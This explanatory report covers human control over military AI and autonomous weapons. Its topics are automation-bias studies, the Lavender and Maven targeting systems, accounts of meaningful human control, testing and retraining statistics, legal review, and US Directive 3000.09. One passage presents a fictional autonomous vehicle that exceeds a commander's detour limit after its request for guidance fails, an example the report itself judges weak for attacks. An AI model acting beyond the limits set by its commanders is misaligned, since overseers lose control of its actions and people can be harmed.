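Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. It can lead operators to act on a false alarm or to miss a threat because no alarm sounded. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

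In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised five times. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

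Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge of and experience with AI, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge makes them more discerning.

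The pattern is plausible, but these percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they aren't rates of automation bias. The top of the scale also has few participants, because only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the civilians. The paper's summary tables give rates of 14% and 23%, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar in both.

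The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of the analysed trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may help, but say they can't prove this.

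A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% correctly and the civilians only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and the cadets may have resisted it mainly because of their skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people.

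Both experiments probably understate the problem in a real control station, for two reasons. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator who first sees "tank, 0.95" may never form an independent view. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who reviews 50 targets a day, using software that is wrong once in 1,000, will meet a mistake about once every 20 working days, after approving hundreds of correct results.

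This suggests showing the operator the image before the label when time allows. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training operators simply to distrust software would therefore replace mistakes caused by overtrust with mistakes like this one.

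### Target-recommendation systems in Gaza and Iran

Some military software recommends targets but doesn't control a weapon. A person must then approve each target, but may do so quickly or with poor information.

Israel's use of two such systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, has drawn the most criticism. Kahn and colleagues write that the systems recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. The main dispute is about how carefully people checked the results.

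In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published allegations from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. They also said that some reviewers spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could catch an error if a suspect's phone now belonged to a woman, but not if it belonged to another man, such as his brother.

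The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

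The public evidence is inconclusive. Six officers can describe what they saw but not what was normal across the army, and a rule requiring independent examination doesn't prove that analysts always followed it. Even on the account Kahn and colleagues prefer, commanders accepted a certain rate of error before a reviewer saw any name. The reviewer could reduce that error only with other evidence and enough time to study it.

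In the United States, the Maven Smart System speeds up the same work. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, and commanders still make the decision.

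The United States struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of that war. One person approving them all that day would have had at most 86 seconds for each, while 20 people working around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each. The real number of reviewers isn't public, and planners may have studied many fixed targets long before the war, so the pace alone doesn't show that the reviews were hasty. But a smaller staff means fewer people who might notice that a building's use has changed since it went on the target list.

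### Competing accounts of human control

Cases like these are why many states and campaigners call for "meaningful" human control. They disagree about what makes control meaningful, and so about what operators need.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, distinguish between choosing from several targets that a program suggests and approving one that it has selected. By default, they would require a person to find each target or choose it from the program's suggestions. They would accept approval alone only in limited cases, such as attacks on military objectives that planners had already identified. Research on automation bias supports this distinction, because choosing forces a person to compare targets, while approval can become a habit. But a list of suggestions can also narrow an operator's attention to the targets on it.

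Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with a veto for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx. They reject weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement after activation, which would rule out Harpy. A supervisor with a veto must stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong, and Hawley considers it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to do this reliably. A veto is therefore easiest to accept for a system like Phalanx, because few harmless objects fit its target profile and the supervisor rarely needs to intervene.

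Other writers see human control as spread across the whole process of planning and attack. Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that target selection starts well before a weapon is in the air. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, commanders set objectives, and staff study, check and rank individual targets. Ekelhof spoke to more than 50 military practitioners and estimates that intelligence personnel do 85% to 90% of this work. Schraagen similarly argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that machines act only within bounds that people set, and that these bounds make human control possible.

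*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into three kinds of measure. Users can limit the weapon's targets, area and operating time, they can keep civilians out of the area, and they can supervise the weapon and intervene. Together, the measures must give the user reasonable certainty about the effects of an attack. Spreading control across stages makes better use of people's time than relying on a rushed decision at the end, since planners can study a target for days. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that planning gives little control over targets that appear unexpectedly after launch. Spreading the work also creates a risk that each person assumes someone else has checked.

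The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define control by two conditions instead of a procedure. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

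These conditions explain how a person can trigger an attack without having control over it. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready gave the decisive command but didn't understand its effect, so his part in the attack fails the tracing condition. The drone that attacked a tank after a bus had stopped beside the tank fails the tracking condition, because its operator would have treated the bus as a strong reason to wait. The conditions are harder to use as a design standard, because they don't specify how many relevant facts a system may miss or how well a person must understand a neural network that its engineers can't fully explain.

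*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. It argues that constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Commanders would instead treat machines somewhat like subordinate units. The commander would state the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine would work out how to achieve the goal.

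In one fictional example, an autonomous ground vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander has told it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%, and the vehicle's message asking for guidance doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour because the purpose of the journey is to save the soldier, and the commander approves it partway through.

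The example makes a good case for delegating navigation but a much weaker one for delegating attacks, because approval after a mistaken strike comes too late to be useful. A human subordinate who finds a bus beside the tank can see why it matters, even if the orders didn't mention buses. A machine can do so only if its software detects the bus and connects it with the commander's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that commanders' intentions need a form that machines can process, and that measuring a machine's "understanding" is an open research problem.

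The five accounts place different demands on displays, time and training:

| Account | Displays | Time | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Evidence about the target and its surroundings, beyond the software's label | Enough to examine and refuse each target | Recognising targets and the software's typical errors |
| Supervision with a veto | The intended target and the time left to stop the attack | Enough to notice, judge and intervene | Practice with rare failures and sudden interventions |
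| Control spread over design, planning and use | The limits in force, expected effects and changes in the area | Mostly before launch | For planners and commanders as well as operators |
| Tracking and tracing | What the system responds to and what it may miss | No fixed amount at the moment of attack | Understanding the system's abilities and one's own responsibility |
| Meaningful human command | The machine's restatement of its orders, its options and its reports | Mostly before the mission, plus time to answer requests | Realistic exercises with the machine |

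Armies can easily underestimate how much training the operators of automated weapons need. According to Hawley, the US Army reduced training for Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system's apparent success had strengthened trust in its automatic mode. Yet more automation often requires more expertise, because the operator has to understand the system well enough to recognise when it is wrong. In 2017 Hawley found that Patriot operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

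## Testing, legal review and updates of systems that learn from data

Operators can learn when to doubt a weapon's software only if someone has measured its errors, and a software update can change those errors. Testers gather evidence in stages, from stored images to real operations. The later stages are more realistic but include fewer trials, because each trial costs more.

### What each stage of testing can reveal

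Engineers first test the recognition model on held-out data, which are labelled images not used to train it. They can run 100,000 images cheaply and get an error rate for every class. The results apply only to scenes like those in the collection, and even there they can be too favourable. If frames from one video of a tank end up in both the training and the test set, the model is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on, which inflates its score. Choosing between models on the same test images also inflates the score. Suppose 20 models are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors. On 1,000 test images, luck alone will typically lift the best score to about 92%. Developers can avoid this selection bias by testing the chosen model on a second set of images that they use only once.

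Simulation runs the complete software, including tracking, planning and permissions, in a computer-generated world. Testers can have a bus pull up beside a targeted tank one second before weapon release, and repeat this ten thousand times with small variations. In the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, Andreas Tolk recommends more simulation, partly because a simulated agent and a real robot may run the same algorithms. This makes simulation good at finding faults in timing and permission logic. It is weaker evidence about recognition, because simulated images lack whatever their programmers didn't think to include.

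In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers feed simulated sensor signals to the real onboard computer. They may have compressed the model to fit a small processor, and the test shows whether it still produces the same outputs on time. Because the signals are simulated, the test doesn't show how dust, vibration or a scratched lens would affect the system.

Range trials use a real vehicle, real sensors and real target vehicles. In the US Air Force handbook *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, Livermore and Leonard (2020) recommend flying new autonomy on a surrogate aircraft with a runtime monitor, and mixing real aircraft with simulated ones. These methods make trials safer and cheaper but less realistic. A monitor that takes over in time can also hide a failure, unless testers record each takeover as a failure. Ranges also lack ordinary civilian activity, such as a farmer driving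 a harvester through the target area, unless testers script it.

Trials with operators show whether crews notice the software's mistakes and understand what their own commands do. A realistic trial might have revealed that an order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" would make them fire. Livermore and Leonard add that Air Force testers used to assume that the pilot was trained and test only the aircraft. Software that does a pilot's job needs something closer to a pilot's training and examination. However, a two-week trial can't reproduce months of boredom and may miss a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 results.

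Monitoring a system in use covers the real enemy, weather and civilians, but often nobody knows what the system's targets actually were. An attack drone destroys its own camera when it strikes, and there may be nobody to check whether the burning vehicle was a tank. If the software overlooks a bus, the bus doesn't appear in the list of detections. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), a Pentagon instruction in force since September requires continuous monitoring of AI performance benchmarks during operations. For target recognition, this would mean analysts checking a random sample of the images, including those in which the software found nothing.

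### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a system has a probability p of attacking the wrong object in any one trial. The probability that it completes n independent trials without such a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, testers set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, p is 0.0099, or just under 1%. A simple approximation for p is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

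A run of 300 trials without a failure sets only an upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails in 1% of attacks would produce such a run about 5% of the time, and one that fails once in 500 attacks would do so 55% of the time. The test doesn't quite rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean about ten mistaken attacks in every 1,000.

Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes far more trials:

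n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

At 20 trials a day, this would take just over four years. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,400. The system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would complete all 29,956 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a system with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

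All this assumes independent trials. If a drone makes ten passes over each of 30 parked tanks, and all ten passes over any one tank give the same result, the 300 passes count as only 30 trials. They support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

Repeated trials in one setting also don't show how a system will perform in others. Suppose a drone never fails in open desert but attacks the wrong object 20% of the time in woodland. If a tenth of its wartime attacks take place in woodland and the rest in desert, its overall failure rate will be 2%, twice the limit that 300 desert trials without a failure seemed to establish.

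To support a failure rate below 1% in every combination of four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and five target classes, testers would need 299 trials without a failure in each of the 60 combinations, or 17,940 in total. They can run fewer trials by choosing combinations that reveal the effect of each factor, a method called design of experiments. This works if terrain and weather affect the software independently, but it can miss a failure that occurs only with trucks, in snow, among trees. Testers can also search for bad combinations in simulation and use their range trials to test those. In practice, a claim that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 attacks will rest mostly on simulation and on assumptions about how well the simulation matches field conditions.

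### Legal review under Article 36

Lawyers also need this evidence to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, so a government that buys a drone abroad can't simply rely on the manufacturer's assurance. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish the result.

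A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. For a rifle, the answers depend mostly on the rifle and its ammunition, because the soldier chooses the target. An autonomous weapon performs part of the target selection, so the reviewer also has to ask whether its users can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions when they use it as intended.

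A reviewer's answer therefore depends on the recognition model, the target profile and the place. The software in the earlier example misreads 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks. It would probably misread none in a desert with 20 civilian vehicles, but about 100 in a district with 10,000. A reviewer could reasonably approve the same drone, running the same code, for the desert and refuse it for the district. Changing the target profile from "tank" to "truck" could also reverse the approval for the desert, because recognising a truck correctly doesn't establish that it is a military objective.

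Legal approval of a system that learns from data should name the version of the model, the target profile and the conditions of use. Even with that approval, the commander still has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful. The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate. A failure rate below 1% in trials is useful evidence, but the reviewer has to decide whether it is low enough given the number of civilians expected to be present and the other precautions available.

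The United States signed but never ratified the Protocol, and reviews weapons under its own policy. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. The directive, reproduced as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) in AGORA, a public collection of AI policies, also requires a legal review when a military service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It doesn't specify how small a change counts as a modification, which matters a great deal if engineers retrain the model every month.

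### How a better model can be worse

Retraining can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it worse for one class, as in this invented test on 10,000 images:

| Class | Images | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Army truck | 3,000 | 85% | 92% |
| Car | 2,800 | 95% | 96% |
| Bus | 200 | 95% | 80% |
| All | 10,000 | 90% | 94% |

The new model misreads 40 buses, while the old one misread 10. If it labels most of them as troop carriers, it is more dangerous to civilians than the old model, even though its overall score is four points higher. In Shaya's experiment with radar images, adding steep-angle images of some vehicle types similarly made the network worse at recognising the others.

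Testers can easily miss such a loss when they have few images of the class. With 20 buses in the test, the same percentages would mean one misread bus for the old model and four for the new one, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Retraining can also make the operators' experience out of date, because the new model can make mistakes on different images even if its accuracy is the same. Operators who had learned to distrust the old model around haystacks may find that the new one has trouble with bridges instead.

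### Four ways to control updates

Repeating all the tests for each new model is the safest response, but it is rarely practical. At 20 trials a day, the 17,940 trials for 60 combinations would take about two and a half years, and monthly updates would have produced another 29 models by then. Full retesting makes sense for a new sensor or a new type of target, when little of the old evidence still applies.

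A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers run on every new version to check that nothing has become worse. It can finish overnight and can include every serious mistake the system has made. Deciding which drops in score matter is harder. Suppose the suite covers 40 classes and, for each class that hasn't become worse, has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the results for the classes are independent, an update that harms nothing will still raise at least one alarm 87% of the time. Engineers can retest the flagged classes on fresh images, and they can tolerate a small drop for tanks but none for buses. The suite also becomes less useful as developers tune their models to it, and it can't include camouflage that the enemy has only just introduced.

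A third approach is to agree in advance what an update may change. Engineers might be free to retrain on new images of existing classes, but need a new review to add a class, lower a threshold or use the weapon in another region. Because even a small batch of new images can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, the limits should also cover measured results. For example, the model must not misclassify more than 0.1% of civilian vehicles as targets. Lawyers could then review these limits once, and engineers would have to show that each update stays within them.

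The Department of Defense combines several of these approaches. It requires appropriate testing of changes made after the initial operational test, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. A new or revised operating state, such as "searching", "tracking" or "awaiting permission" in a drone, requires additional tests. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A retrained model could leave the states and the transitions between them unchanged and still mistake four times as many buses for troop carriers, so the most demanding of these tests might not apply to it.

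The fourth approach is to ban learning after fielding. A weapon that adjusts its own model in the field soon differs from the version that was tested, and drones that learn separately also come to differ from one another. The drones also have no reliable source of correct labels. A drone that labels a harvester as a tank and then trains on that label will become more confident in the mistake, and an enemy could feed it misleading examples. Lundgren and Wood conclude that systems which learn in real time almost certainly can't undergo the testing that fielding requires.

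Such a ban should cover changes to the learned model, but not every adjustment to the surroundings. A CFAR detector, for example, also adapts to its background, but it does so by a fixed rule that engineers can test. The ban should still allow engineers to collect the drones' recordings, retrain the model at a base and release one tested version to the whole fleet. Drones would adapt more slowly because they couldn't learn from what they saw an hour ago, but this seems a small loss compared with being unable to predict what the weapon will do.

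Someone also has to control who can install an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore shouldn't be able to replace a recognition model without that approval, even to improve it.

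### How fast approval should be

The military case for updates within days is that a slow process keeps a bad model in use. When Project Maven's models couldn't cope with snow and Russian tanks, waiting a year for a new test report would have benefited Russia. The Department of Defense treats fast updating partly as a safety feature. Its directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, in part so that they can correct unintended behaviour in time.

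The case for installing updates quickly depends on how often they contain hidden faults. Suppose a fleet's model misidentifies ten civilian vehicles a day. A sound update would reduce this to one, so each day of delay adds nine errors, but a faulty update would raise it to 100. Installing updates without testing then does more harm than good, on average, if more than about 9% of them are faulty. A two-day test that catches nearly all faults would add 18 errors when the update is sound and prevent 90 a day when it catches a fault. Waiting 30 days for a signature on a sound update would add 270 errors and provide no new information about the model.

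Much of the Pentagon's delay seems to come from how it organises testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. These figures cover entire weapons, not software updates. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) treats such problems as a sign that plans were unrealistic from the start. It recommends involving testers earlier and testing in repeated short cycles. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases already include some of these practices, but its policies for most large programmes largely don't.

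Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to speed up weapons delivery mainly by reducing oversight. In May 2025 he ordered cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether the Pentagon's new weapons work. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* reports that the order reduced the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Hegseth argued that the office slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, while former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* feared the loss of an independent check. In November 2025 he ordered the Pentagon to reduce test oversight across the department and modernize its test facilities.

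The effects of the staff cuts were visible by mid-2026. GAO found that the remaining staff had to cover more programmes, some of them outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. POGO, which campaigns against government waste, reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the office dropped 99 programmes from its oversight list. GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors, so the staff cuts may explain only part of it.

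The other 95 or so fast-track programmes may still be tested, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves, but they have lost an outside check on whether those tests were hard enough. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's directive also relies on this office to direct how much retesting a changed system needs.

The White House's June 2026 memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for standard test methods and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* cautions that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to kill allied soldiers or civilians, so that host countries would restrict American bases.

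The pressure to approve weapons quickly has continued, particularly for those that shoot down drones. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The following month Hegseth reissued guidance meant to speed up approval of such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These weapons are fairly good candidates for quick approval because most of their targets have nobody aboard, although aircraft near an airport may be carrying people.

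None of this evidence shows how often a faulty recognition model reaches troops, or how long approval of a retrained one takes. Still, the best way to save time seems to be to shorten the waits between tests rather than the tests themselves. An update that stays within agreed limits and passes an up-to-date regression suite could reasonably go out within days, with the old model kept ready in case the new one fails. A new target class, a new region or more authority to fire should take longer, because the old evidence may not apply.

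Even the fast route requires data from earlier versions for comparison and people to maintain the tests. The test office relies on a contractor's repository for its digital test data, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) asks whether the Pentagon should develop its own.

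## Rules that states have set or are negotiating

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so designers work mainly from the general law of armed conflict and from national policies. The American Directive 3000.09 is one of the most detailed public policies, but it binds only the Department of Defense. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the United States had no government-wide policy when the Department revised the directive in 2023, so an armed drone flown by an intelligence agency would fall outside it.

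### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a design

The directive's main requirements translate into design features fairly directly, but each leaves an important question open:

| Requirement | What the design needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | Displays that show the target and what the system will do next | How much judgment, and at what moment |
| Limits on time and area | A clock, a position monitor and a response when a limit is near | How long and how large |
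| Ending an engagement | An automatic cut-off, and a stop command if a person supervises | Whether a person must be able to stop every attack |
| Resistance to tampering | Verified commands and updates, and protected software | How strong the protection has to be |
| Technology that staff can audit | Records of sensor data, model version and permissions | What to record and how long to keep it |

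The first requirement, in full, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which the United States left the term vague on purpose, because the right level depends on the environment. The rule covers commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come before launch. An officer who studies an area and sends a weapon like Harpy to search it for radars might satisfy the rule without seeing the target.

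Engineers can test the interface, but they have no test for "appropriate". The interface has to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This should prevent misunderstandings like the one over the Patriot "ready" order in 2003.

The limits on time and area work best together. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 33 kilometres in 20 minutes, so with only a 20-minute limit it could attack anywhere within about 3,500 square kilometres. Adding a two-kilometre radius reduces that area to about 13 square kilometres. However, the directive sets no maximum for either limit and only requires engagements to stay within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". That could allow a nine-hour search of a whole district if the commander intended it.

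A weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits must end it or get further input from the operator. If it has lost its link, it can only end the engagement. But a weapon that is still inside its limits doesn't need contact with anyone. This rule wouldn't have stopped the drone that attacked a tank after a bus had stopped beside it, because the drone was inside its area with six minutes left. The directive doesn't set a limit on time without contact, but where it requires a senior review, officials must check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", which would give them grounds to demand one.

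The directive also does not require that a person be able to halt every attack. Only operator-supervised systems are defined as allowing this. The Department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. For a weapon out of radio contact, this would have to happen automatically. A runtime monitor could deactivate a drone that leaves its area, but it could not respond this way to most recognition mistakes.

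Resistance to tampering can conflict with the requirement for auditable technology. A drone that erases its memory on capture keeps its recognition model from the enemy but destroys the record of what it attacked. Designers can reduce this conflict by having the drone transmit the important records before it erases them, if the link still works.

The directive defines failure broadly enough to include failures caused by jamming, false signals and decoys, so a mistaken attack still counts as a failure if the enemy fooled the sensor. But minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which the directive doesn't quantify.

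### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The exemptions cover a good deal, as these examples show for weapons without an earlier approval:

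| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that only attacks targets its pilot has locked on to | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun defending a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No | It protects people from attacks that leave little time |
| Supervised gun defending an uncrewed vessel against drones | No | Defence of unmanned vehicles has its own exemption |
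| Autonomous jammer used against enemy electronics | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Munition that searches an area for radars | Yes | It selects targets and is not defensive |
| Drone intended for both lock-on and area search | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |

The last example matters for drones that gain functions through software updates. A manufacturer might sell a lock-on drone as semi-autonomous and later add an area-search mode. The drone would then need senior review even if crews rarely used that mode.

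The exemptions for defensive guns apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. But equipment can have people inside it, as the aircraft that Patriot units shot down in 2003 did, so a system can plausibly qualify for the exemption and still kill people by mistake. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on the waiver, so a weapon exempted from review in an emergency may stay in service for years.

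### Why the directive is not a ban

People inside the military have misread the directive as a ban on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". The 2023 revision didn't introduce a ban. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

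Officials could therefore approve a weapon that selects people as targets, if it met the other requirements. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. This seems to go beyond the text, which sets conditions for such weapons and a procedure for approving them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have approved several such weapons, rejected them all or never received a proposal.

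### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported the deadline, which fell in early September.

As of early December, the latest public version of the directive appears to be the one from 2023. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline by issuing a revision without publishing it.

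The memorandum describes the revision only in general terms. The White House wants fewer barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read strictly, this would exclude a drone that searches for targets without a radio link, because nobody can monitor or correct it in flight. A looser reading would allow the drone if engineers could fix its software after a bad strike. The revised directive would have to specify which reading applies, or leave the choice to each programme.

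Outside experts at Just Security also want the Pentagon to specify how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group", and those at CSIS want the directive to cover software that assigns targets to weapons.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego's office objected to the 90-day deadline for the revision, arguing that it raised doubts about whether anyone had properly analysed the added risk to American troops. Gallego asked Defense Secretary Hegseth to answer six questions within two weeks. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by software that only recommends targets. This question matters because the 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that produces a target list might well fall under that exclusion. He also asked whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the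 Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

He had no draft to criticise, so he objected to what a hurried revision might remove. He had some reason to expect looser rules, because the Pentagon had already cut its independent test office, but a short deadline could also produce a stricter text.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put more of the policy into law. Its draft defence bill of 10 June, which Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes, would write the existing review process into statute and spell out what human judgment requires. Systems would have to:

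- allow human operators to supervise them and intervene or end an engagement
- include a fail-safe mechanism that enables manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and it would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

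For most drones, these requirements are stricter than the directive. Manual control needs a working link, so a literal reading would rule out any weapon that keeps attacking after the link fails. Under a looser reading, a weapon would have to allow manual control only while the link works, and an attack could continue after jamming had removed that control. The drafters and drone designers would have to settle which reading applies before the requirement had much effect.

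Keeping records is similarly difficult because an attack drone usually destroys its own memory on impact. It could transmit its last image and recognition score shortly beforehand, but heavy jamming might block the transmission entirely.

The House committee's version is shorter and mostly leaves the details to the Pentagon. Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass, and Congress had not enacted either version by early December.

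Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to field such systems faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Under the White House's schedule, the directive would be due for another review before then.

### Positions in the treaty talks

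States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. They disagree mainly over whether the existing law of armed conflict is enough.

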